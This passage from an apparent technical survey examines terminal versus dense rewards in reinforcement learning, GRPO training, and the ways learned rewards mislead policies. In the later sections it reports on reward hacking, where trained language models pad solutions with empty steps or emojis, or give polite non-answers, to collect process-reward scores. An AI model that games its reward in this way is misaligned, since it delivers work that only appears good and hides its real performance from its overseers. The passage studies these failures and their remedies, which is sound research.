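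The labels may be part of the problem, because when the discriminator trains on every token, each token in a wrong solution is labeled bad, including those before the first mistake. These labels are dense but contain no more information about where the solution went wrong than a single label at the end.

The training method also limits what a dense reward could achieve. Fanconi and colleagues average the token rewards over each solution before GRPO compares the group, so every token in a solution still gets the same advantage. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether token-level rewards improve credit assignment. It shows only that the average of many token scores was usually no better as a reward than one score at the end.

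The fixed answer check did better than all three discriminators in all nine combinations. It beat the best of them by about 1 to 5 percentage points, though some of these differences were within the margin of error. The discriminator's labels also depend on comparing final answers, with the expert's answer in place of an answer key. These results give no reason to replace a reliable answer check with a discriminator.

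Fanconi and colleagues provide only indirect support for continually retraining the discriminator. They warn that a discriminator with too few updates falls behind the policy, which makes its reward noisy and easier to hack. They trained their discriminator for 250 steps before they began training the policy, but their ablations don't include a discriminator frozen at that point.

The token scores were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. With the densest version, this drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The discriminators could also choose among finished solutions. In 26 of 27 tests, picking the highest-scoring of 16 was more accurate than picking one at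 random. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, was for the Qwen2.5-7B policy that had done badly when trained on every token.

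## How much a terminal reward slows learning

A terminal reward can slow learning in two ways. The agent learns almost nothing until its first success, and after that it still has to work out which of its actions mattered. The wait for a first success can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while the time needed to work out which actions mattered usually grows much more slowly.

### Waiting for the first success

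If any step to the left ends the episode, an agent choosing at random reaches the end of the ten-step corridor on average once in 1,024 episodes, the same rate as with the ten-step limit. In a twenty-step corridor, it succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. Even in the ten-step corridor, the agent needs about 3,070 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The wait for the reward grows exponentially with the corridor's length when mistakes are final, or when a step limit leaves no time to correct them. If the agent can undo its mistakes and has no step limit, the wait grows more slowly. Random movement then takes it to cell 10 after 110 steps on average, and to cell 20 of a longer corridor after 420.

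Researchers call a task a combination lock if one wrong action puts the reward out of reach. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses one to show that an algorithm that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess all the right actions at once. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a lock in which random actions earn the main reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and leaving the right path sometimes earns a small reward.

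An agent with a memory can open the ten-step lock quickly, because the end of an episode reveals that the last step was wrong. If it never repeats a step that ended an episode, it fails at most ten times, once per cell. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about plain combination locks. But a policy-gradient method given only the final reward can't use this information, because an episode that ends after one step and one that ends after nine both return 0. The figure of 1,024 therefore applies to random search, and a better algorithm can open the lock in far fewer episodes.

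### A lower bound for every algorithm

No algorithm can avoid this slowdown if the agent gets no information before the end of the episode. Suppose every state looks the same, a wrong choice doesn't end the episode, and only the final reward shows whether all the choices were right. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) shows that, with A actions and m steps, this problem is equivalent to choosing among A^(m−1) slot machines when only one pays. The exponent is m − 1 because the last step only reveals the result.

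Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences earns the terminal reward. Random guessing takes 1,024 attempts on average to find that sequence. Never repeating a failed sequence only halves the average, to about 512.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) extends the idea to agents that see detailed observations. These observations are random codes that carry essentially no information about the right actions, so the number of ordinary episodes needed to learn a lock of length L is 2^Ω(L), which grows at least exponentially with L.

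These bounds assume that the agent starts with no information about which sequence is likely to be right and can practise only on the full task. Learning can be much faster without the second assumption. According to *TorsionNet* (2020), random exploration of a lock with T steps takes on the order of 2ᵀ samples, but an agent that first learns locks of one step, two steps and so on needs only about A × T³, where A is the number of actions. With two actions and twenty steps, this reduces the samples needed from about a million to roughly 16,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

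Replacing the goal reward with a penalty for each step can also speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about Q-learning with estimates that start at zero. With a reward of 1 at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a reward of −1 per step, the initial estimates are optimistic, so the agent keeps trying new actions, and learning time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A neural network may lose this advantage, because lowering its estimates for tried actions can also lower its estimates for untried ones.

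Sowerby and colleagues confirmed the advantage of the step penalty on a chain of 60 states. They also found that a denser reward, which gave the same small bonus at each of 19 subgoals, led to slower learning than a step penalty with a reward at the goal. Terminal rewards therefore slow learning compared with well-designed dense rewards, but not compared with all dense rewards.

### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

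A language model rarely starts from random guesses, so its wait for a first success depends on how often it can already solve the prompt. GRPO also needs a failure in the same group for comparison. If each answer is correct with probability p, all G answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ and all succeed with probability pᴳ. For groups of 16, the chances are:

| Success rate | All 16 fail | All 16 succeed |
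|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 85% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 19% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 90% | almost 0 | 19% |
| 99% | almost 0 | 85% |

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, whether they were all wrong or all right. Using a fixed baseline instead of the group mean wouldn't solve this. With a baseline of 0.1, each wrong answer would have an advantage of −0.1, and the update would make those answers less likely without indicating which others are better. If the policy never succeeds, these updates average out to zero.

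Mixed groups also differ in how much they teach. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of G answers are correct, the update equals

[√(k(G − k)) / G] × (mean ∇ log π of the correct answers − mean ∇ log π of the wrong ones)

The first factor is 0.5 for an even split, 0.24 for one success in 16, and zero if all the answers agree.

Bay and Yearick then applied the formulas for silent groups (those with identical rewards) to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of 8 attempts, 44% would be silent, compared with 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. They say that 11.2% would be silent at any size, because the model solved those problems either every time or never. That figure is too high, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem still has a 53%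 chance of failing it 64 times in a row.

Even when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the policy can still change if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this on 190 problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The KL term, which only limits how far the policy moves, dominated the updates.

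### Filtering prompts by difficulty

The simplest remedy is to discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) calls this dynamic sampling and reports that training reached the same performance faster with it. But generating the discarded answers still takes computation, and filtering doesn't make rare successes easier to find. At a success rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain both successes and failures, so each usable group requires about 108 answers on average.

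Bay and Yearick measured this trade-off in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable parameter. Dynamic sampling improved performance on the hardest quarter of prompts fastest, but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. They did not test dynamic sampling on a real language model.

Newer methods try to avoid generating the useless groups:

- *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate before sampling and keeps those with intermediate rates.
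- *Where Groups Split* (2026) also favours prompts that are likely to give mixed groups. This improved GRPO on mathematics and logic for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.
- *ReNCE* (2026) samples first but filters more strictly. It keeps a prompt only if some answers are right and at least half are wrong, and permanently removes prompts with a success rate above 80%. The 50% limit worked significantly better than removing only silent groups.

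*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) lists more than a dozen related methods, several of which favour prompts that the policy solves about half the time. All of them avoid prompts that the policy can't yet solve, so they help it solve those only if practice on easier prompts carries over.

Another approach is to create differences within groups whose answers all earned the same terminal reward. RL-ZVP, a method described in *EP-GRPO* (2026), does this by basing the advantages on how uncertain the policy was at each token. A dense reward can also separate answers that have the same final result, as in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which used groups of four conversations. But at full weight, the dense reward led to a score 16.6 points lower on held-out scenarios than in training. Held-out scores were higher than training scores without the dense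 reward and with it at half weight.

Silent groups don't fully explain why some prompts are slow to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used groups of 8 and counted how often each prompt contributed to an update. Slow-learning prompts contributed on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. Yet 35 of the 156 slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt. The policy learned little from these 35 prompts even though their groups contained both successes and failures.

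### How noise grows with episode length

When some episodes succeed and others fail, the terminal rewards show which episodes went better but not which actions were responsible. Suppose an agent makes T random choices between left and right, and only one of them determines whether the episode succeeds. Each choice has its own score, as in the original corridor, and the baseline is 0.5.

The advantage is then 0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. The gradient ∇ log π for each choice is also 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which way the agent went. For the decisive choice, the advantage and the gradient always have the same sign, so with a learning rate of 1 every episode moves its score by 0.25 in the right direction. Every other score also moves by 0.25, but up or down at random.

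These random movements average out to zero, but their variances add up to 0.0625 × (T − 1). Averaged over N episodes, the typical size of the noise is

0.25 × √((T − 1) / N)

If an episode has ten choices, it takes nine episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the useful signal, and if it has 1,000 choices, it takes 999. The variance of the update therefore grows in proportion to the length of the episode, and it can grow with the square of the length if each step also adds its own random reward to the return.

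In this example the noise is harmless, because the other choices don't affect the result. But a neural network's choices share parameters, so random updates to irrelevant choices can also disturb the decisive one. Training then needs larger batches or smaller updates. This could help explain why Chan and colleagues' runs with a single final reward became less stable as film reviews got longer.

A reward immediately after the decisive choice would remove the noise from all later choices. It would also remove the noise from earlier choices if the algorithm credited each action only with its immediate reward.

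The final results contain more information than this update uses. An agent that knew that a single choice decided the result could rule out any choice that failed to match it. After 20 episodes, the chance that any of the 999 irrelevant choices had matched every result would be about 1 in 1,000.

The choice of algorithm also matters in theory. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model rewarded only for a completely correct answer. With a constant learning rate, the paper's bound on the error grows in proportion to the answer's length. If the learning rate shrinks when the gradient is large, this factor disappears, up to logarithmic terms.

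### Recovering step rewards from final results

Final results may contain enough information to estimate the missing step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this can work on recorded data. They take episodes labelled only with their total reward and fit a reward function whose step values add up to the recorded totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these estimates.

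Suppose an episode consists of choosing A or B, then C or D. The total rewards are 0.7 for AC, 0.5 for AD, 0.5 for BC and 0.3 for BD. Comparing them shows that A is worth 0.2 more than B, and C 0.2 more than D, even though no step has its own label.

For n recorded episodes of H steps each, the error in the estimated return of a policy is, up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

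Here |R| is the number of reward functions considered, which must include the true one, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage, and a lower value is better. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair at a given step to how often the recorded policy did.

For a given error, the required number of episodes grows with C and with the cube of the task length H. Doubling the task length could therefore require eight times as much data, though this growth is much slower than exponential. The number of episodes needed to learn from step rewards also depends on C. Jia and colleagues conclude that final results are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

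Good coverage is a strong requirement. If a random policy recorded the data in the ten-step corridor, it took the last step to the goal in only 1 of 1,024 episodes, whereas the best policy takes it every time. C is then 1,024, so the difficulty of finding a success remains. If 10% of the recorded episodes had succeeded, C would be 10. Because this method fixes the estimated rewards before training, the data must also cover every policy that training might produce. Jia and colleagues describe more cautious algorithms that need coverage of only the best policy.

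Coverage is especially difficult for language models. In the example with four totals, A and B led to the same state, from which the recorded policy sometimes chose C and sometimes D. If they led to different states, the data might contain only AC and BD, and nobody could tell whether the first or second choice caused the difference of 0.4. When a language model's state is all the text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that the data then have to cover whole answers. If the recorded policy gave each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the new policy gives each a probability of 1, the coverage coefficient C is about 38,000.

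The theorem also compares final results only with step rewards that add up to the same total. If the task's own reward is a single check at the end, those step rewards are zero until the last step, so revealing them would not help. Human labels such as those in PRM800K can add information that the final check doesn't contain, so the theorem doesn't show that process reward models are unnecessary.

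The equivalence can also fail when an agent collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that final results are almost as good as step rewards if some fixed set of data could cover all the policies well. But it also gives examples of two-step tasks with a d-dimensional reward function. In these tasks, the number of episodes needed grows with d² if the agent sees the reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the sum.

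### Process and outcome rewards in a small language model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul found a large advantage in rewarding steps rather than only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO, with five answers per prompt and the same settings in every run. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for overly long answers.

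| Reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The gap of 10 percentage points between the pure rewards is too large to be explained by the choice of the 1,319 test questions alone. But Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much of the gap came from luck in training. The same uncertainty applies to the dip at 10% process reward, which they attribute to conflicting signals.

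The experiment provides little evidence about the timing of rewards, because the process reward was a single number for the whole answer and GRPO could still give every token the same advantage. The benefits of the process reward probably came from partial credit, which makes identical rewards in a group less common, and from the additional information in the reference solutions.

The effect on the quality of the reasoning is also unclear. The paper's abstract says that process rewards led to more valid steps and more appropriate lengths, but the paper's results on 45 questions show the opposite. Only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome rewards, and the process-only solutions were further from the reference solutions in length. With the mixture of 90% process reward, 60% were well formed.

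### How much depends on the starting policy

The wait for a first success depends most on the starting policy. A model with a 10% success rate needs ten attempts on average to succeed once, while a model with a one-in-a-million rate needs a million. This is why Vasan and colleagues could use accidental successes to predict whether their robots would learn.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that with outcome rewards, the number of reward checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting model's probability of giving the right answer. If the model guesses at random among k tokens, α is 1/kᴺ for an N-token answer. Process rewards, which indicate after each token whether the answer is still correct, reduce the number of checks to the order of N × k. For a ten-token answer with two options per token, that is about 20 checks instead of 1,024. In their experiment, examples with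 a starting probability near zero stayed near zero with outcome rewards but improved with process rewards.

This comparison favours process rewards because it assumes that they contain no errors and that each prompt has exactly one correct answer. Real mathematics problems usually have many valid solutions, so a model has more ways to earn its first reward.

More deliberate exploration can reduce the number of reward checks, but it doesn't remove all of the computation. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies a simplified class of language models. Some algorithms need few checks even when good answers are very rare under the starting model. But every algorithm in this framework has to generate roughly as many answers as it takes to find a good one by chance, unless the KL penalty keeps the target policy close to the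 starting one.

A terminal reward is a reasonable choice if the policy already succeeds on a few percent of attempts, and usually a poor one if it almost never succeeds. The success rate can change during training. If practice on easier prompts raises the success rate on a harder prompt from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of 16 attempts rises from under 2% to 56%.

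## How a learned reward can point the wrong way

When a policy almost never succeeds, a learned reward can provide guidance that a terminal reward lacks, but it can also mislead the policy from the first update. Some learned rewards favour long or short episodes regardless of what the agent does in them. Others mislead when the training algorithm adds them up, or when they respond to features of the data that have little to do with the task. Stopping training early does not reliably fix this, because the wrong incentive exists before training begins.

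### When every step pays or every step costs

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Suppose an agent idles for 100 steps and the discriminator gives each step a D of 0.5. With γ at 1, the agent earns 0.69 per step, or about 69 in total. Another agent copies the expert well, at D = 0.9, and succeeds in ten steps. It earns 2.30 per step but only about 23 in total, because success ends the episode. An agent that idles for at least 34 steps earns more than that.

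Some implementations use log D instead, which is never positive. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign. The table shows the total reward for four kinds of episode.

| Episode | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 idle steps, D = 0.5 | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |
| Expert-like success in 10 steps, D = 0.9 | 23.0 | −1.1 | 22.0 |
| Clumsy attempt lasting 50 steps, D = 0.2 | 11.2 | −80.5 | −69.3 |
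| Crash after 2 steps, D = 0.1 | 0.2 | −4.6 | −4.4 |

With log D, a skilled imitator still gets the most reward by finishing the task, but an agent that can only manage the clumsy attempt gets much more by crashing immediately. AIRL's reward has the same problem early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's and most of the policy's rewards are negative.

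In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how strong this bias can be on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for each step it stayed up and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

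Retraining the discriminator closed the loophole between cells 8 and 9 in the corridor, but it is only a partial remedy. It can reduce the reward for idling towards zero but cannot turn it into a penalty, because −log(1 − D) is never negative. Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and each extra step earns a reward of 0.69 again.

Kostrikov and colleagues work through a small example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the policy returns to the first state once before finishing. Two of its four steps are then the expert's opening move, one is the step back and one is the final move. The best discriminator gives a D of 1/2 to the opening move, 0 to the step back and 2/3 to the final move. With γ at 0.99, the detour earns a total discounted reward of 2.44, while the expert's direct route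 earns 1.78.

Even a perfect judge of single actions would not fix this. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a discriminator that pays R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, an agent can finish and collect R. Or it can alternate for ever between a wrong action and an expert action that returns it to the same place, which is worth

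γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. At the usual value of 0.99, it is about 50 times as much.

### Scoring what happens after the end

The bias arises because most implementations assign a reward of zero to everything after an episode ends. Zero is the worst possible reward if all the others are positive, and the best if they are all negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The expert's recordings enter it too, so the discriminator can learn a reward r_a for being there. The return from the last real step T is then

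r_T + γr_a + γ²r_a + … = r_T + γr_a / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and −log(1 − D) as the reward, an agent that idles forever at D = 0.5 collects a return of 69.3, while one that finishes the task in ten expert-like steps collects 22.0 from those steps. If the absorbing state also has D = 0.5, it adds 62.7, which brings the return for finishing to 84.7, more than idling. If the policy rarely finishes but the expert always does, D for the absorbing state rises, and the return for finishing rises with it.

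The team tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly with the team's full method. However, their pseudocode uses AIRL's reward formula, so the absorbing state may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Jena and colleagues tested this correction in five small grid worlds and found a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava also ends the episode. The table gives success rates over three training runs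 with 20 test episodes each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

On GoToDoor, the absorbing-state method succeeded about as often as an agent that opens a door at random. All four doors lead to the same absorbing state, whose reward can be much larger than the reward lost by one wrong action. Separate absorbing states for success and failure might help, but the designer would then need a way to tell success from failure.

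AIRL's formula seems to do better in the table, but all five tasks reward finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues were concerned that agents using this formula end episodes too early on tasks like Hopper. Jena and colleagues didn't test such tasks. They also wrote their own version of the absorbing-state method with a different learning algorithm, which may have weakened it.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learned rewards, includes a quick test for the bias. In two of its tasks, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. The reward for each step is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. A biased algorithm does well on one task and badly on the other, so a designer needs to run both.

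### Earning reward by adding steps

Process reward models can have the same flaw as −log(1 − D). If each step's score is a probability between 0 and 1 and the training algorithm adds up the scores, every extra step increases the total.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, and the model learned to exploit its learned reward. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model added its score for each step. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93, and then steps that contained a single word or an emoji. At 0.95 each, six empty steps would earn more than a correct answer. The total for this response was 146.

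The reward model may have scored the early steps correctly. Gao and colleagues used Math-Shepherd's hard labels, which count a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it, and that is possible after a step like "Understand pattern". The later steps got low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the published example, but these still added to the total. If unhelpful steps had scored zero or less, the agent would have gained no reward by writing them.

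Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.4 earns −0.5. Extra steps can no longer earn anything, and bad ones cost something.

The other repair, which they call Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. It omits the last step's score because the answer check already covers that step. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The rewards add up to the first step's score, here 0.9, however many steps the solution has. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, and those from the third onwards add up to 0.3. An algorithm that credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards therefore credits it with only its own score.

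The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Answer check only | 30.6% |
| Answer check and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Answer check and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Answer check and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Answer check and Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer check, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

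Training on raw step scores left the model much worse than before. The outcome reward model was also learned, but it did no harm because it gave only one score, at the end, so the policy could not collect it repeatedly. The damage came from adding up positive step scores, and a hand-written bonus for each step could have had the same effect.

The repairs clearly removed the harm, but there is weaker evidence that they added much benefit. The best combination beat the answer check alone by less than one percentage point on this model. Gao and colleagues did find an improvement over the answer check on nearly every measure across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Simpler remedies looked less promising because, on artificial solutions with repeated steps, a fixed penalty per step or dividing by the solution's length could still leave the repetitive version with a higher score than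 the original.

### Using the lowest score

A solution with one serious mistake is usually wrong, however good its other steps are. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore replace the sum of the step scores with the lowest one. Every step up to and including the worst gets the lowest score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. To approximate this with ordinary reinforcement learning code, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight:

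wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

At a small temperature T, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, their plain sum is 2.6. Their weighted sum is 0.205 when T is 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used. Adding ten empty steps that score 0.9 each raises the plain sum to 11.6 but the weighted sum only to 0.212.

One study trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. When the step rewards were simply added together, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. The reward model tended to score planning steps higher than attempts to solve the problem, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. This happened even though the reward model could give negative scores, so negative scores alone are not enough to prevent this failure when rewards are summed.

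Training with the lowest score remained stable for more than 200 steps. It raised the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on the answer check. It also reached the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many steps.

At about step 270, the policy began to exploit the reward in another way, replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or writing nothing. A polite reply contains no mathematical mistake, so even its lowest step score is high. The reward model also scores each step without the text that follows, so the score cannot reflect that the reply ends there. The 49.3% comes from the best saved checkpoint, and a designer who trained longer without an independent test might have ended up with a model that gives these replies.

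Cheng and colleagues found that adding an answer check for 10% of the problems prevented this failure in their main run and raised the average score to 53.3%, 5 points higher than with the answer check alone. But 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 questions, on which the score was 82.5% instead of 60%.

Small details of the calculation can also introduce a bias. In one version, the team subtracted the average step reward of the other answers from each step's reward. An answer with more steps then lost more in total, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one step.

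### Long, plausible and wrong

Extra steps can give a wrong solution more reward than a correct one, even when the steps have real content. Suppose a process reward model gives 1 for each good line of reasoning and −1 for each bad one, and a correct final answer adds 1. A correct five-line solution gets 6, while a 20-line solution with 18 good lines, two bad ones and a wrong answer gets 16.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for such cases in VersaPRM, a dataset with about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Its step labels are 1 and −1, as in the example. They added each solution's step labels to its final reward and found the solution with the highest total for each question. The table divides all the solutions by whether the final answer was correct and whether the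 total was the highest for its question.

| Reward | Correct, highest | Correct, not highest | Wrong, highest | Wrong, not highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean-centred labels | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With the original labels, about 30% of the top solutions were wrong. The 44.8% figure includes correct solutions that scored below another correct one, so it overstates the problem. In those cases, training would still lead to a correct answer, though perhaps a longer one than necessary.

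Delta's total still includes the first step's label, so Delta didn't remove the problem. A wrong solution with a good opening earns 1, while a correct one with a bad opening earns −1 + 1 = 0. Some of the 13.5% may also come from questions for which every recorded answer was wrong. Delta's safety depends on how the designer weights it. In Gao and colleagues' training, a correct answer was worth 5 and Delta's total was between 0 and 1, so a wrong answer couldn't earn more than a right one.

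The mean-centred version subtracts a solution's average label from each of its labels. Labels of 1, 1, −1 and 1 become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which sum to zero. Only the final reward then affects the total, so every correct solution scores higher than every wrong one. Forbes and colleagues got the same result with a version of the method that some of them had tested on Montezuma's Revenge. Like potentials, mean-centred labels have no effect on an algorithm that compares only the totals of whole answers.

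Forbes and colleagues show that the original labels reward some wrong answers more than right ones. Because they analysed stored solutions and did not train a policy, they could not measure how often a model would learn to produce such answers.

### A real expert feature but poor play

A discriminator can also give a misleading reward when it relies on features unrelated to the task. If the expert's recordings have a slightly different background colour from the policy's, the discriminator can tell them apart by colour alone. The policy can't change the background, so all its actions receive a similar low reward and it learns little about the task. If the recordings differ in something the policy can change, such as speed, it may earn more reward by moving more slowly without getting better at the task.

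A robotics experiment, *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), is a less clear-cut case. It used GAIL to train agents to play a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which each player uses a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. Training was stable, and the discriminator's accuracy was 55% to 60%, which is close to chance and can be a sign of successful imitation. But the agent drifted passively towards the centre. In games against itself, it moved its peg into its own goal about 0.20 times per episode, compared with 0.16 for a behaviourally cloned policy.

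Sohm and colleagues tested what the discriminator had learned by changing only the distance between the peg and the ball in recorded expert moves. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0. Staying near the ball was part of the expert's behaviour, and the expert's training had included a reward for it.

But D varied only between 0.50 and 0.52 across all the distances tested. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, an agent would get about 0.69 per step far from the ball and 0.74 next to it, so almost all of its reward would come from continuing to play. A rank correlation measures only how well a reward orders situations, so it can be strong even when the differences in reward are too small to learn from.

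The researchers don't claim that this weak signal caused the poor play. The expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, but the GAIL agent could use up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator could therefore have separated the two by speed alone. That is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 55% to 60%, because a simple speed threshold would have classified nearly every step correctly. Accuracy may have stayed low because the team paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the agent's behaviour exceeded 75%. A run with the same speed limit for the expert and the agent would be a better test.

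The experiment does show that a stable training curve and a sensible-looking feature do not prove that a learned reward works. Sohm and colleagues suggest that a designer could also use such a discriminator to find features to reward by hand.

### Which errors do the most damage

In most experiments, researchers can't measure exactly how wrong a reward is, because they can't calculate the true reward for every answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can calculate it. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to work out exactly which features determine each decision.

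The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for misstating the decision. Precision (P) is the share of cited features that matter, and recall (R) is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation includes. If three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three, precision is 0.375 and recall is 1, so the true reward is 0.55.

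The team then trained the model on flawed versions of this reward. One version, the sufficiency reward, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It gives the padded explanation a full score of 1.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured two properties of each flawed reward on a set of prepared explanations:

- **Selection error** is the probability that the reward prefers the worse of two explanations whose true rewards differ. A tie counts as half an error.
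- **The signed gap** is the average difference between the flawed reward and the true one. If it is positive, the reward is optimistic.

Suppose three explanations have true rewards of 1, 0.55 and 0.2, and the sufficiency reward gives them 1, 1 and 0.4. It ties on one of the three pairs and ranks the other two correctly, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or 0.17. Its signed gap is 0.22, so it is optimistic. A reward that subtracted 0.3 from every true value would be further from the truth on average, but its selection error would be zero, and group-relative training would cancel the constant.

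The 4-billion-parameter model started with a true reward of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps. Where the table shows two results, they come from separate runs.

| Training reward | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise in each feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
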